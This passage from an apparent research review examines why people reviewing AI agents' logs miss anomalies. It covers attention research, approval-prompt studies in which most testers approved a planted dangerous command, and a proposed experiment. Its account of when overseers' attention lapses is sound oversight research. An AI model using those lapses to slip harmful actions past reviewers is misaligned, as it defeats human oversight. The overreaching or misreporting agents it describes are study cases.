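Adamo, Gereke and colleagues combine these ideas in their attentional template theory. According to the theory, a found target becomes the person's new attentional template, the mental representation of what they are looking for, and they hold it in working memory. This leaves less capacity for recognising another target and directs attention towards things that resemble the first. Both effects should fade as the template leaves working memory, so people should do better if they keep searching. The theory does not treat stopping the search early as a significant cause of misses,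 which is hard to reconcile with the forest experiment.

*The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (Adamo and Schmidt, 2024) tested this theory in four experiments with T and L shapes. People missed the second target more often when it differed from the first in shape and rotation. In one experiment, a brain response associated with recognising targets was also weaker when the two targets were dissimilar.

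These results support the theory, but the effect of similarity appeared only when the search lasted a second or less. The reviewer in the opening example reaches the password file more than 20 seconds after leaving the database command. If templates fade as quickly when people read logs, the theory can't explain that miss. A deliberate expectation could last much longer. For example, a reviewer who has concluded that an agent is careless with databases may look for database changes through the rest of the log. Experiments with Ts and Ls provide little evidence on whether this happens.

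### When the first target is the hard one

Most of these experiments pair an obvious target with a faint one, partly so that people will usually find the obvious one first. The results show that finding something easy can make people miss something hard, but in the opening example the hard item comes first.

The explanations lead to different predictions about this case. If the first target uses up attention or memory, a harder one should make people miss the second more often. If people stop because they have found what they were asked to find, its difficulty shouldn't matter much, although a reviewer who has spent several minutes on one entry may be more tempted to finish. If people look for more of the same, the similarity between the two targets should matter more than the difficulty of the first.

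The nearest thing to a test in radiology is a 2001 study by Berbaum and colleagues of patients with several injuries. The effect was smaller when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor. If minor fractures are harder to find, a harder first target was associated with fewer later misses. But the study can't separate difficulty from two other possible explanations. Two minor fractures are more alike than a major and a minor one, and a major fracture may seem so important that the reader pays less attention to anything else.

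Adamo, Gereke and colleagues also cite an experiment with letters in which people missed a second target after finding the first when both were faint. The first target therefore doesn't have to be obvious for this to happen, but the experiment doesn't show that a faint first target makes the effect worse.

The forest experiment provides a little evidence about finding the harder target first, because lay participants sometimes found the faint face first. The published percentages imply that this happened in 50 of the 720 two-face scenes, including those in which they found only the faint face. They went on to find the obvious face in 40 of the 50 (80%), compared with 95% when it was alone. By the usual measure, finding the hard target first appears to make people much more likely to miss the easy one.

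In nearly all the other scenes, participants had found the easy face first, and the usual measure discards those scenes. With P(A) at 0.95 and s at 40 ÷ 336, Becker and colleagues' formula gives an expected figure of only 69%. Participants did somewhat better than that, so there is no sign that the hard face made them miss the easy one. The calculation uses group averages and only 50 scenes, so it can't rule out a real effect, but it shows how easily the selection bias could make one appear when none exists.

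A faint face is also hard to see, whereas the database command is hard to judge. No search experiment appears to vary how hard the first target is to judge while keeping the second the same.

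## Slower effects of a hard item on the next one

The reviewer in the opening example read the password file more than 20 seconds after leaving the database command, so neither a blink nor an early end to the search explains the miss. But slower kinds of carry-over from one item can affect how people handle the next for seconds or even minutes.

Some of these effects depend on how much effort the first item took, and others on whether the person has finished with it. The difference matters because reviewers can't avoid hard entries, but they can often choose whether to settle one before reading on. Suppose Ana and Ben each spend two minutes on the same database command. Ana marks it for report and moves on. Ben can't decide, so he reads on, meaning to come back to it. If effort causes misses, they are equally likely to miss the password file, but if leaving the decision open does, Ben is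 more likely to miss it.

| Effect | What happens | How long it lasts | Is Ben worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological refractory period | The second of two quick responses has to wait for the first | Under a second | Only while he is still thinking about the command |
| Switch cost | People are slower just after they change tasks | Usually under a second, perhaps more than 10 seconds | Possibly |
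| Resumption after an interruption | People need time to find their place and sometimes get it wrong | Seconds | Yes, when he goes back |
| Memory load | Remembering one thing makes it harder to do another | As long as they have to remember it | Yes |
| Attention residue | People keep thinking about an earlier task | Probably minutes | Yes |
| Workload history | A change in demand affects later performance | Up to nine minutes or more | No |

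### A response that has to wait

The psychological refractory period resembles the blink, and the central bottleneck described earlier could cause both. In a typical experiment, people respond as fast as they can to two signals, such as a tone and then a letter. In one experiment in *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking*, people took 1,350 milliseconds to respond to the second signal when it came soon after the first, but 703 milliseconds when the signals were 1,200 milliseconds apart.

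People respond late but usually correctly. In *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm*, error rates were low and did not depend on the gap between the signals. In *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, the delay was 255 milliseconds, and errors on the second task depended only on how hard that task was. The delay also passes quickly. Asuako, Stojan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multitasking* that response times level off once the signals are between about 400 milliseconds and a second apart.

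The delay does cause errors if the second item disappears in the meantime. Duncan, Roberge and colleagues (2020), in *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing*, had 24 people identify which of four tones they heard and then say which side of a small square had a gap. A mask replaced the square after 133 to 183 milliseconds. People made more mistakes about the gap when the square came 300 milliseconds after the tone than when it came a second after. In three further experiments, the researchers removed other possible causes one at a time, such as switching from hearing to sight or from one hand to the other, and accuracy still fell at short intervals.

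The difficulty of the first task matters while people are working on it. Duncan, Roberge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Brisson and Jolicoeur in which a hard tone task weakened the brain's early response to a shape that followed. This happened when people had to tell four versions of the shape apart, but the response was largely intact when they only had to detect a target.

For Ana, any such delay ends within about a second of her verdict. If Ben keeps thinking about the command as he reads, he may take longer to process each new entry. That should mostly slow him down, because the entries stay on the screen, but he would be more likely to miss something if he kept scrolling at his usual pace.

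### Changing tasks

Working out whether an agent was allowed to change a database is a different task from recognising a leaked password. Psychologists use "task set" to mean the goals and rules a person applies to a task. Asuako and colleagues describe two explanations of why people are slower just after switching tasks. The first is that the old task set stays active and interferes until it fades. The second is that people need time to replace the old task set with a new one, and once they have, nothing carries over.

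If the old task set has to fade, a hard first task could do more harm than an easy one. Allport, Styles and Hsieh found in 1994 that people lost more time when they switched from naming the ink colour of words to reading the words than when they switched the other way, even though reading is easier. This is probably because people have to suppress the habit of reading to name the colour, and the suppression outlasts the task. A reviewer who has been ignoring everything except database permissions might likewise be slow to notice a password in plain text.

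Driving-simulator experiments suggest that a distracting task can have a longer effect. Drivers who also did a changing mix of other tasks were still slower to brake up to 11.5 seconds after one of them. The University of Münster's *Braking reaction times during driving still increased 10s after distraction* suggests that this happened because the drivers had to reconfigure their task sets.

Asuako and colleagues tested whether switching between the extra tasks was responsible. Forty-three young adults made two simulated drives of about 25 minutes each. Roughly every 21 seconds, they had to type a three-digit number or give an argument about a topic such as electric cars. On one drive, they did the same kind of task 15 times in a row, and on the other the kind changed every time. They drove about equally well on both, so switching between the extra tasks didn't noticeably worsen their driving.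 Dividing their attention between driving and an extra task could still have worsened it, since they had to do that on both drives.

Even an effect lasting 11.5 seconds would have ended well before Ana or Ben reached the password file. The drivers also braked late, which is different from failing to notice that they had to brake.

### Losing one's place

Ana and Ben both have to interrupt their reading and look back at earlier entries to judge the database command. Altmann and Trafton proposed in 2002 that a suspended goal fades like any other memory unless the person rehearses it or comes across a reminder. People therefore need a moment to resume a task after an interruption, and sometimes they resume it in the wrong place.

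Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick measured in 2014 how often people lost their place in a task with steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of these errors, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. People did not make more mistakes of other kinds, so they did each step about as well as before.

If the same is true of logs, a reviewer who returns from a detour is more likely to skip an entry than to misjudge one. Skipping an entry that contains a leaked password is still a miss. Difficulty matters indirectly, because a hard entry usually takes longer to check. Difficulty matters less in a log than in the experiment, since the entries remain visible and a reviewer who isn't sure where they stopped can reread a few.

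Ana and Ben have each made one detour by the time they read on. Ben will have to make another when he returns to the command, and then find his place in the log again. Ana may also have moved on at a better moment. In *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload*, people's workload dipped briefly whenever they completed part of a task, and dipped more after a larger part. Recording a verdict completes part of the review. However, a lower workload at that moment doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes afterwards.

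### Keeping a question open

Ben has to remember that the command is unresolved, and perhaps also the database's address and what he still wants to check. Akyürek and Hommel in 2005 and Visser in 2010 tested how a memory load affects the attentional blink by having people hold a set of items in memory while they looked for two targets in a stream. Spalek and colleagues report that a larger set made people worse at identifying the second target, but by about the same amount at every lag between the targets.

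Unlike the blink, a memory load lasts until the person no longer needs to remember the items, as when Ana has recorded her verdict and can forget the address. Akyürek and Hommel proposed that remembered items compete with new ones for a place in working memory. Spalek and colleagues used the same idea to suggest why a hard first target lowers accuracy at every lag. If they are right, difficulty lowers accuracy only to the extent that it leaves people with more to remember.

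The remembered items can affect the blink itself if people need them to judge the first target. *Symbiosis of executive and selective attention in working memory* (Vandierendonck, 2014) cites a later experiment by Akyürek and others in which the blink increased when people had to decide whether the first target belonged to the set they were remembering. It is unclear how far a memory load makes people more distractible. Vandierendonck describes one series of experiments in which a larger load made people more susceptible to misleading items beside a target, but also a study using arrows in which a load reduced the effect of the misleading items.

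Holding something in memory may do less harm when people set their own pace. In the visual search experiments by Gorbunova and colleagues, remembering colours or shapes did not make people worse at finding a second target. Those displays stayed visible, as a log does. Remembering the address may therefore slow Ben down without making him miss much.

Attention residue is a broader effect, in which thoughts about an earlier task persist after a person has moved to another. Sophie Leroy, who studies how people organise their work, introduced the term in 2009. In two experiments, she found that people had trouble turning their attention away from an unfinished task and did worse on the next one. These results make attention residue the clearest reason to expect a difference between Ana and Ben.

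But finishing the first task prevented the problem only when people had finished it under time pressure. So Leroy's results don't imply that Ana is safe once she has clicked a button. If she still doubts her verdict, she may go on thinking about the command almost as much as Ben does. A quick, firm decision would probably help more than a slow one that leaves her uneasy, although a quick decision is also more likely to be wrong.

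Ben may be able to stop thinking about the question without settling it. Leroy and Glomb found in 2018 that people who had to interrupt a task did better on the next one if they first made a brief plan for their return. Ben could write down what he has established about the database and what he still has to check. The note would also leave him less to remember and help him find his place later.

None of these experiments tested whether people miss rare anomalies, so they can't show how many more Ben would miss. They do suggest that leaving the command unresolved is a separate problem from its difficulty. An easy entry could occupy Ben just as much if he can't settle it, for example because he is waiting for a colleague to confirm a permission.

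### After the demand drops

Workload history, which researchers often call hysteresis, is the influence of earlier work on later performance. It could affect Ana as much as Ben, because they put in the same effort.

In *Effect of Workload History on Task Performance*, Cox-Fuenzalida had 198 students listen to streams of digits and press a key whenever three digits in a row were odd, even and odd. This pattern occurred ten times every three minutes. After training and a baseline session, 104 of the students worked for nine minutes with a digit every 0.8 seconds. The pace then dropped without warning to a digit every two seconds for another nine minutes.

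At the slow pace in the baseline session, these students had missed about 8% of the sequences. After the pace dropped, they missed 11% to 12%, and they had not recovered by the end of the nine minutes. False alarms also increased, from about 0.2 to 0.5 per three minutes. The students had therefore become worse at telling the sequences from other digits, rather than more reluctant to press the key.

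The effect is small, at three or four more misses per hundred sequences. The students missed far more, 29% to 34%, while the pace was fast. They did better once the pace slowed, but not as well as they had earlier at the same slower pace.

The other 94 students went from the slow pace to the fast one. They got no worse at first, but in the last three minutes they missed 39% of the sequences, compared with 32% at the fast pace in the baseline session. Cox-Fuenzalida concludes that a change of pace in either direction can worsen performance.

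The students may simply have been getting tired. To check this, Cox-Fuenzalida had another 37 students work at a steady pace for 18 minutes and found no significant decline. But only 19 of them worked at the slow pace. A decline as small as the one in the main experiment would probably have gone undetected in a group that size, so fatigue remains a possible cause.

Researchers also disagree about why a drop in demand might harm performance. M. L. Matthews suggested in 1986 that people go on using a strategy that suited the harder work, while Cox-Fuenzalida thinks they are recovering from that work. If people were still trying too hard, they should make more false alarms, and if they were recovering, they should miss more. The students did both, so the result doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

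Matthews's own experiment is a little closer to log review. People searched displays of up to 12 strings of characters for an arithmetic statement and judged whether it was true. They did worse for up to a minute after the work suddenly became easier, despite a few seconds' pause between displays. However, Cox-Fuenzalida points out that Matthews compared them with people who had spent the whole session on easy displays, so the groups differed in their earlier workload as well as in the sudden change.

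Other experiments found the opposite. In 1975, Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl found that people got better at detecting signals after the event rate dropped, and worse after it rose. *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* (Kim, House and colleagues, 2019) cites another experiment in which people improved after demand dropped. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* describes the harm from workload changes as robust, which seems too strong given these results. *Hysteresis in mental workload and task performance* (2016) adds that such effects are transient.

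Almost all of this work varied how fast items arrived or how many there were, and kept the demand high for minutes at a time. It doesn't show that two minutes on one hard command would have a similar effect. It is more relevant to a reviewer who reaches an easy stretch after a long series of hard entries.

Howard, Innes and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past and Present Indicators of Human Workload to Explain Variance*, studied shorter periods. They had 121 students track one or four of ten moving dots for 15 seconds at a time and press a key whenever a red square appeared. Slow responses to the square indicated that a student had little attention to spare. Students whose responses had been slow over the previous 60 to 90 seconds tracked the dots less accurately, even after the researchers accounted for the number of dots tracked, their current workload and how well they had done on the previous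 trial.

This association was also small. When earlier responses were 100 milliseconds slower, the odds of classifying a dot correctly were about 5% lower. For someone who is right 90% of the time, that is a drop in accuracy of about half a percentage point. The association appeared in nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that the earlier workload caused the later mistakes, because a student whose mind was wandering would also have responded slowly and then tracked the dots badly.

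Howard and colleagues compared periods in which the number of dots was the same, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the association. The association was with how occupied each student was. By that measure, Ben may have a higher workload than Ana when they reach the password file, even though the command was equally hard for both.

### When a hard item makes people more careful

A hard item may also make people do better on the next one. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* describes theories that people miss more during a long watch because the work is so undemanding that they get bored and start to respond mindlessly. If these theories are right, a difficult command after a hundred harmless entries could bring a reviewer's attention back to the log.

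The Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word, provides more direct evidence. Naming the colour is harder when the word spells a different one, for example when "red" appears in green ink. After a conflicting word, people usually handle a conflict in the next word better, apparently because the difficulty makes them concentrate harder on the ink.

This extra care seems to depend on what else people are doing. Vandierendonck describes three experiments by Soutschek and colleagues that combined the Stroop task with various memory tasks. People still adjusted after a conflict when they only had to remember up to six digits, but not when they had to keep changing what they remembered, for instance by doing mental arithmetic. The role of working memory is uncertain, however, because a study of individual differences in a similar task found no sign of it.

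Based on these results, Ana might read the next entry more carefully than usual, because she has just dealt with a hard one and has nothing left to work out. Ben would lose that advantage if he were still reasoning about the database, but perhaps not if he only had to remember to go back to it. In the Stroop experiments, though, people adjusted on the very next word and to the same kind of conflict, so the extra care might not last 20 seconds or help with an anomaly as different as a leaked password.

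## What has been measured in people overseeing AI agents

No published study appears to have tested whether a difficult anomaly in an agent's log makes people miss a later one. But researchers have measured how often people miss a single bad action or result, and the miss rates are high. Several ordinary causes could explain these rates without a difficult earlier anomaly.

### One dangerous command per session

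The largest study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

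Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each session had only one planted command, so the study can't show whether one anomaly affects how reviewers handle the next. Unlike people doing ordinary work, the testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison.

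Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. Claude Code users in general reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at about the same rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to block a dangerous command than a harmless one.

The decline from 17% to 5% may reflect which testers saw the later dangerous commands, rather than individual testers getting worse. Someone who approves everything without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one, so the later commands may have gone mostly to fast approvers, unless the vendor timed the swap in a way that prevented this.

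Anthropic might still be able to use these sessions for a rough check on carry-over, because the genuine prompts must have varied in difficulty. If the vendor recorded response times, Anthropic could test whether people approved the dangerous command more often just after a prompt that had taken unusually long for them.

### Several bad requests per person

Two smaller studies gave each person several bad requests and also counted the good requests that people wrongly rejected. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way the request alone didn't reveal. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built several steps earlier from the full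 invoices.

The 20 volunteers who saw a plain approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and rejected 8% of the harmless ones. Another 20, who also saw the user's instructions and a chronological log of the agent's steps, approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests and rejected 12.5% of the harmless ones. A rough calculation from these totals gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.3 with the plain prompt and 1.6 with the log. Some of the misses with the plain prompt therefore came from missing information, and closer attention would not have prevented them.

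In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

Some of the approvals in Yan's study may reflect preference rather than a failure to notice. In this group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan used two orders of the same actions, so the action before a given anomaly sometimes differed between participants. That could allow a crude test of carry-over, but a very weak one, because only 34 people were split between the two orders.

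### Judging an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people. The participants, employees of a large technology company, checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed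 the error, because the log itself was wrong.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. That is a poor test of the answer, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly.

In the third study, another 12 people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. They used the usual log for four answers and a new display for the other four. The published percentages and average ratings imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the usual log and none with the new display.

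Participants in these last two studies gave one verdict on each answer. A single error made an answer wrong, so participants had no reason to look for another. The studies therefore provide no evidence about second errors.

### After a visible failure

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether reviewers miss a second anomaly. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an obvious defect and one with a silent defect. The obvious defect made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. The program with the silent defect passed the check, so participants had to find the problem themselves. The instructions had warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

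Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Most of them tried to do more than run the compulsory check:

| What participants did | Number of the 71 tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the program in some further way | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

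They fixed the other two defects less directly. In five tasks, participants had the revealing evidence in front of them but didn't realise what it meant, much like the reviewer in the opening example.

Twelve people encountered the silent defect immediately after the obvious one in each round and fixed 12 of 24. Six others had a correct program in between and fixed one of 11. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). If dealing with the first defect had left people with less attention, they should have done worse on the next task and better after a gap. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest instead that the obvious defect briefly made people more careful.

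That is a plausible reading, but six people are too few to establish it. Task difficulty also varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the obvious one in a round. This comparison is imperfect because by the second round everyone had already seen an obvious failure.

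The results don't show what happens after a hard first anomaly, because the failed check and the comment made the first one easy. The tasks also took several minutes each, far too long to test for an attentional blink. At most, the study gives a weak reason to doubt that finding an easy defect harms performance on the next task.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of careful review, using smart glasses to track where participants looked and a watch to record heart and breathing measures. Participants made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute when they fixed a silent defect than when they missed one, at 147 compared with 167. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute on the one they fixed. The heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between fixed and missed defects.

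Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing (62% when they found the defect, 43% when they missed it), and may have been reading or thinking. But finding a defect creates work, so part of the extra time may be a result of finding it rather than the reason they found it.

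### How developers review agents' work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its actions. They did most of their checking afterwards. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people who watched an agent use websites helped it avoid manipulative designs, but their attention narrowed and the work was mentally demanding.

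Some developers also described shortcuts, such as treating a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The volume of code made thorough review hard, and developers took longer to understand code they hadn't written. When an agent corrected one mistake, developers often had to recheck everything in case it had changed something else.

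Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors people miss. But if these habits are common, most review is self-paced, and an attentional blink is unlikely to matter much. Agents have also improved since these interviews, so developers may now check the agents' work differently.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who supervise agents do less of the underlying work themselves and so gradually lose the skills to judge it, and repeated approvals wear down their attention. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that people approve without much thought.

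Mitchell and colleagues base this argument mainly on research into older forms of automation, studies of generative AI and people's own reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a complicated plan. This difference might make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw how their first three programs had performed, and then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. People who improve within one session could still lose skill over months, which none of these experiments measured.

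### Attention as a limited budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a system that scores each action an AI agent proposes and either allows it or sends it to a human reviewer. In Turan's simulation, each review uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention, so the system has to choose which actions to send.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. If C is the capacity and n is the number of reviews so far, the reliability is:

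max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 reviews, and a fifth after 65. Turan applied these catch rates to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify. Sending all the actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer tired less.

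Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions about fatigue. No people took part in the simulation. Turan also measured how far reviewers agree about which actions are risky, but those reviewers were language models playing three different characters. Anthropic's results suggest that a study with real people, which Turan calls for, would find a very different curve, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

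The model also can't be used to test whether a hard first anomaly makes reviewers miss a second, because it gives hard and easy reviews the same attention cost. If a hard review counted as, say, ten easy ones, the reviewer would be less reliable on every later action, because attention never recovers in the model. An attentional blink, however, would affect only the next fraction of a second.

### Misses that need no hard first item

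People watching for a rare signal tend to detect it less often over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this finding and notes that detection also worsens as signals become rarer. If the decline in Anthropic's study isn't due to differences between fast and slow testers, it fits a vigilance decrement, but it could also come from learning. After 50 harmless prompts, people have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A rest should help a tired reviewer but would do little to change that expectation.

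Detection doesn't always decline during a session. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants found more silent defects in the second round, even though their physical arousal gradually fell. Feedback and practice evidently outweighed any loss of vigilance.

Rarity can cause misses even when a reviewer is fully alert. When anomalies are rare, nearly all mildly suspicious entries are harmless, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before flagging one. In the signal detection model described earlier, suppose that sensitivity stays at 2.0 and the reviewer sets the criterion to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible:

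| Share of entries that are anomalies | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Anomalies caught | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | The same | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times as much | 58% | 4% |

The anomalies are equally easy to recognise in all three cases. A reviewer who understands how serious a miss is will flag more entries, but will still miss more of the anomalies than when they are common.

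The approval studies fit this pattern. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests were unsafe, and people with a plain prompt rejected 45% of them. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions went too far, and people blocked 59.6% of those. Anthropic's testers met one clearly dangerous planted command per session and blocked 13.6% of these commands. However, the studies also differed in other ways. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work, while reviewing was the main task in the other two studies. Participants in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also had other work to do, and only 8.6% of the 303 noticed that someone had compromised their agent.

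A third possibility is that people approve prompts out of habit, without considering them. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. This suggests that they can be critical when they expect to make a real decision, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. Without automatic approval, users can face hundreds of prompts in a session.

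People may also stop checking because they are wrongly confident. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked better distinguished the defects they fixed (4.1 on average) from those they failed to fix (3.5).

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people using the usual log rated their confidence at an average of 5.0 out of 7 when they correctly accepted an answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so low confidence was no longer a useful sign that they had accepted a wrong answer. People missed the same number of errors with both displays.

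Habitual approval and the rarity of anomalies fit Anthropic's results best. Most of the misses were already there early in the session, so a vigilance decrement can explain at most the later decline. In the programming study, most participants did examine the code, so misplaced confidence and poorly chosen checks are a better explanation. All of these results can be explained without a difficult first anomaly.

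But habitual approval can't explain the opening example, since a reviewer who spends a minute or two comparing database addresses isn't accepting entries without thought. Rarity doesn't obviously explain it either, because finding one anomaly gives the reviewer a reason to be more suspicious. A hard first anomaly could still make an engaged reviewer like this miss the second.

### The missing experiment

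To test this, researchers could prepare three versions of each log that differ only in the first anomaly. In one, an agent changes a live database, and the reviewer has to compare its address with earlier entries to see that it is live. In another, the agent runs the same command, but the address plainly identifies the live system. In the third, the command is harmless. A leaked password file appears later in every version. As with the forest scenes, each participant would see only one version of each log.

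The password file could come one, four or twenty entries after the database command. The researchers should vary this distance by moving the command and leaving the file where it is. If they moved the file instead, larger distances would also put it later in the log, and a decline in reviewers' vigilance over time could look like an effect of distance.

Some logs should have no second anomaly, so that participants can't learn to expect one after the first. Each person might read 24 logs:

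| First item | Logs with the password file | Logs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard anomaly | 6 | 2 |
| Easy anomaly | 6 | 2 |
| No anomaly | 6 | 2 |

The password file is then equally likely to appear whatever comes first. If each log has 40 entries of 30 words each, it would take five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so the 24 logs would take two hours plus the time spent on hard entries. About 3.5% of the entries would be anomalies, which is probably still more than in most real logs.

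One group would read at their own pace, and another would watch the entries scroll past at a fixed speed. At normal reading speed, the scrolling version would test whether people miss entries while they are still thinking about an earlier one. To test for a blink, the researchers would need a third version with actions that people can recognise at a glance, some of them less than half a second apart. The possible causes predict different results:

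| Cause | Self-paced log | Scrolling or fast version |
|---|---|---|
| A longer blink after a hard item | Little or no difference | More misses after the hard item, but only at very short distances |
| Still thinking about the first item | Slower reading, perhaps a few more misses | More misses after the hard item until the person has finished with it |
| Stopping after one anomaly | More misses after either anomaly | More misses after either anomaly |
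| Vigilance decrement, rarity or habit alone | Similar misses whatever comes first | Similar misses whatever comes first |

The researchers would also have to count false alarms, especially in the entries just after the first item, to check whether people had only become more reluctant to flag anything. Recording whether each person resolved the first item before moving on would help too, since leaving it unresolved could matter more than its difficulty.

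The main analysis should include every password file, whether or not the person found the first anomaly. People who find a hard anomaly are probably reading more carefully than those who miss it. Excluding those who miss it, as attentional blink researchers do, would compare careful readers of the hard version with nearly all readers of the easy one, and could hide a harmful effect.

An experiment needs about 40 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a within-person effect of 0.46 standard deviations. If people catch 60% of the password files after an easy anomaly, and each person reviews six logs of each kind, an effect of that size means they catch about 47% after a difficult one, a drop of about 13 percentage points. Detecting a drop of ten points would take about 66 people.

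Finding out how long the effect lasts would take many more people, because each person reads only two logs for each combination of difficulty and distance. If the hard anomaly lowered detection by 13 points in the next entry and had no effect twenty entries later, the researchers would need more than 200 people to show that the two distances differ. These figures are for each version of the task and ignore differences between logs, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. They are still well below the 1,053 testers Anthropic recruited.

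## In what order to show the items

Until someone runs that experiment, a review tool should usually show the actions within a run in the order they happened. It can rearrange the runs in a queue much more freely, but doing so to avoid carry-over would probably prevent few misses. Ordering the queue by risk matters more when reviewers don't have time to read everything.

### Order within a run

Reviewers can see some anomalies only by reading several entries in sequence. Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords because it needs one to connect to a database, and twelve entries later it uploads a debugging report to a support site. Both actions are allowed. But if the agent copied the passwords into the report in between, the upload leaks them, and a reviewer can tell only by following the passwords from one entry to the next. A tool that sorted entries by risk might show the upload before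 the entries that explain what was in the report.

The order of events also determines what the agent was allowed to do. Restarting a server may be harmless at first but become an anomaly once the user has told the agent to leave the server alone.

In the opening example, the database command and the leaked password file belong to the same run, so no rule for ordering the queue could have separated them. A tool could still highlight the log entry for the password file without moving it, or let the reviewer check that entry first and then read the run from the beginning.

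Runs can depend on each other too. One agent may write a script that looks harmless until another agent runs it an hour later with wider permissions. A tool should keep such runs together and in time order, and rearrange only runs that a reviewer can judge separately.

### What rearranging a queue can change

If hard runs make people miss anomalies in the next run, it would help to have nothing important after them. But every hard run has another run after it unless it is the last in the queue. In a queue of 40 runs with eight hard ones, seven or eight runs come directly after a hard one in any order. The order only determines which runs those are:

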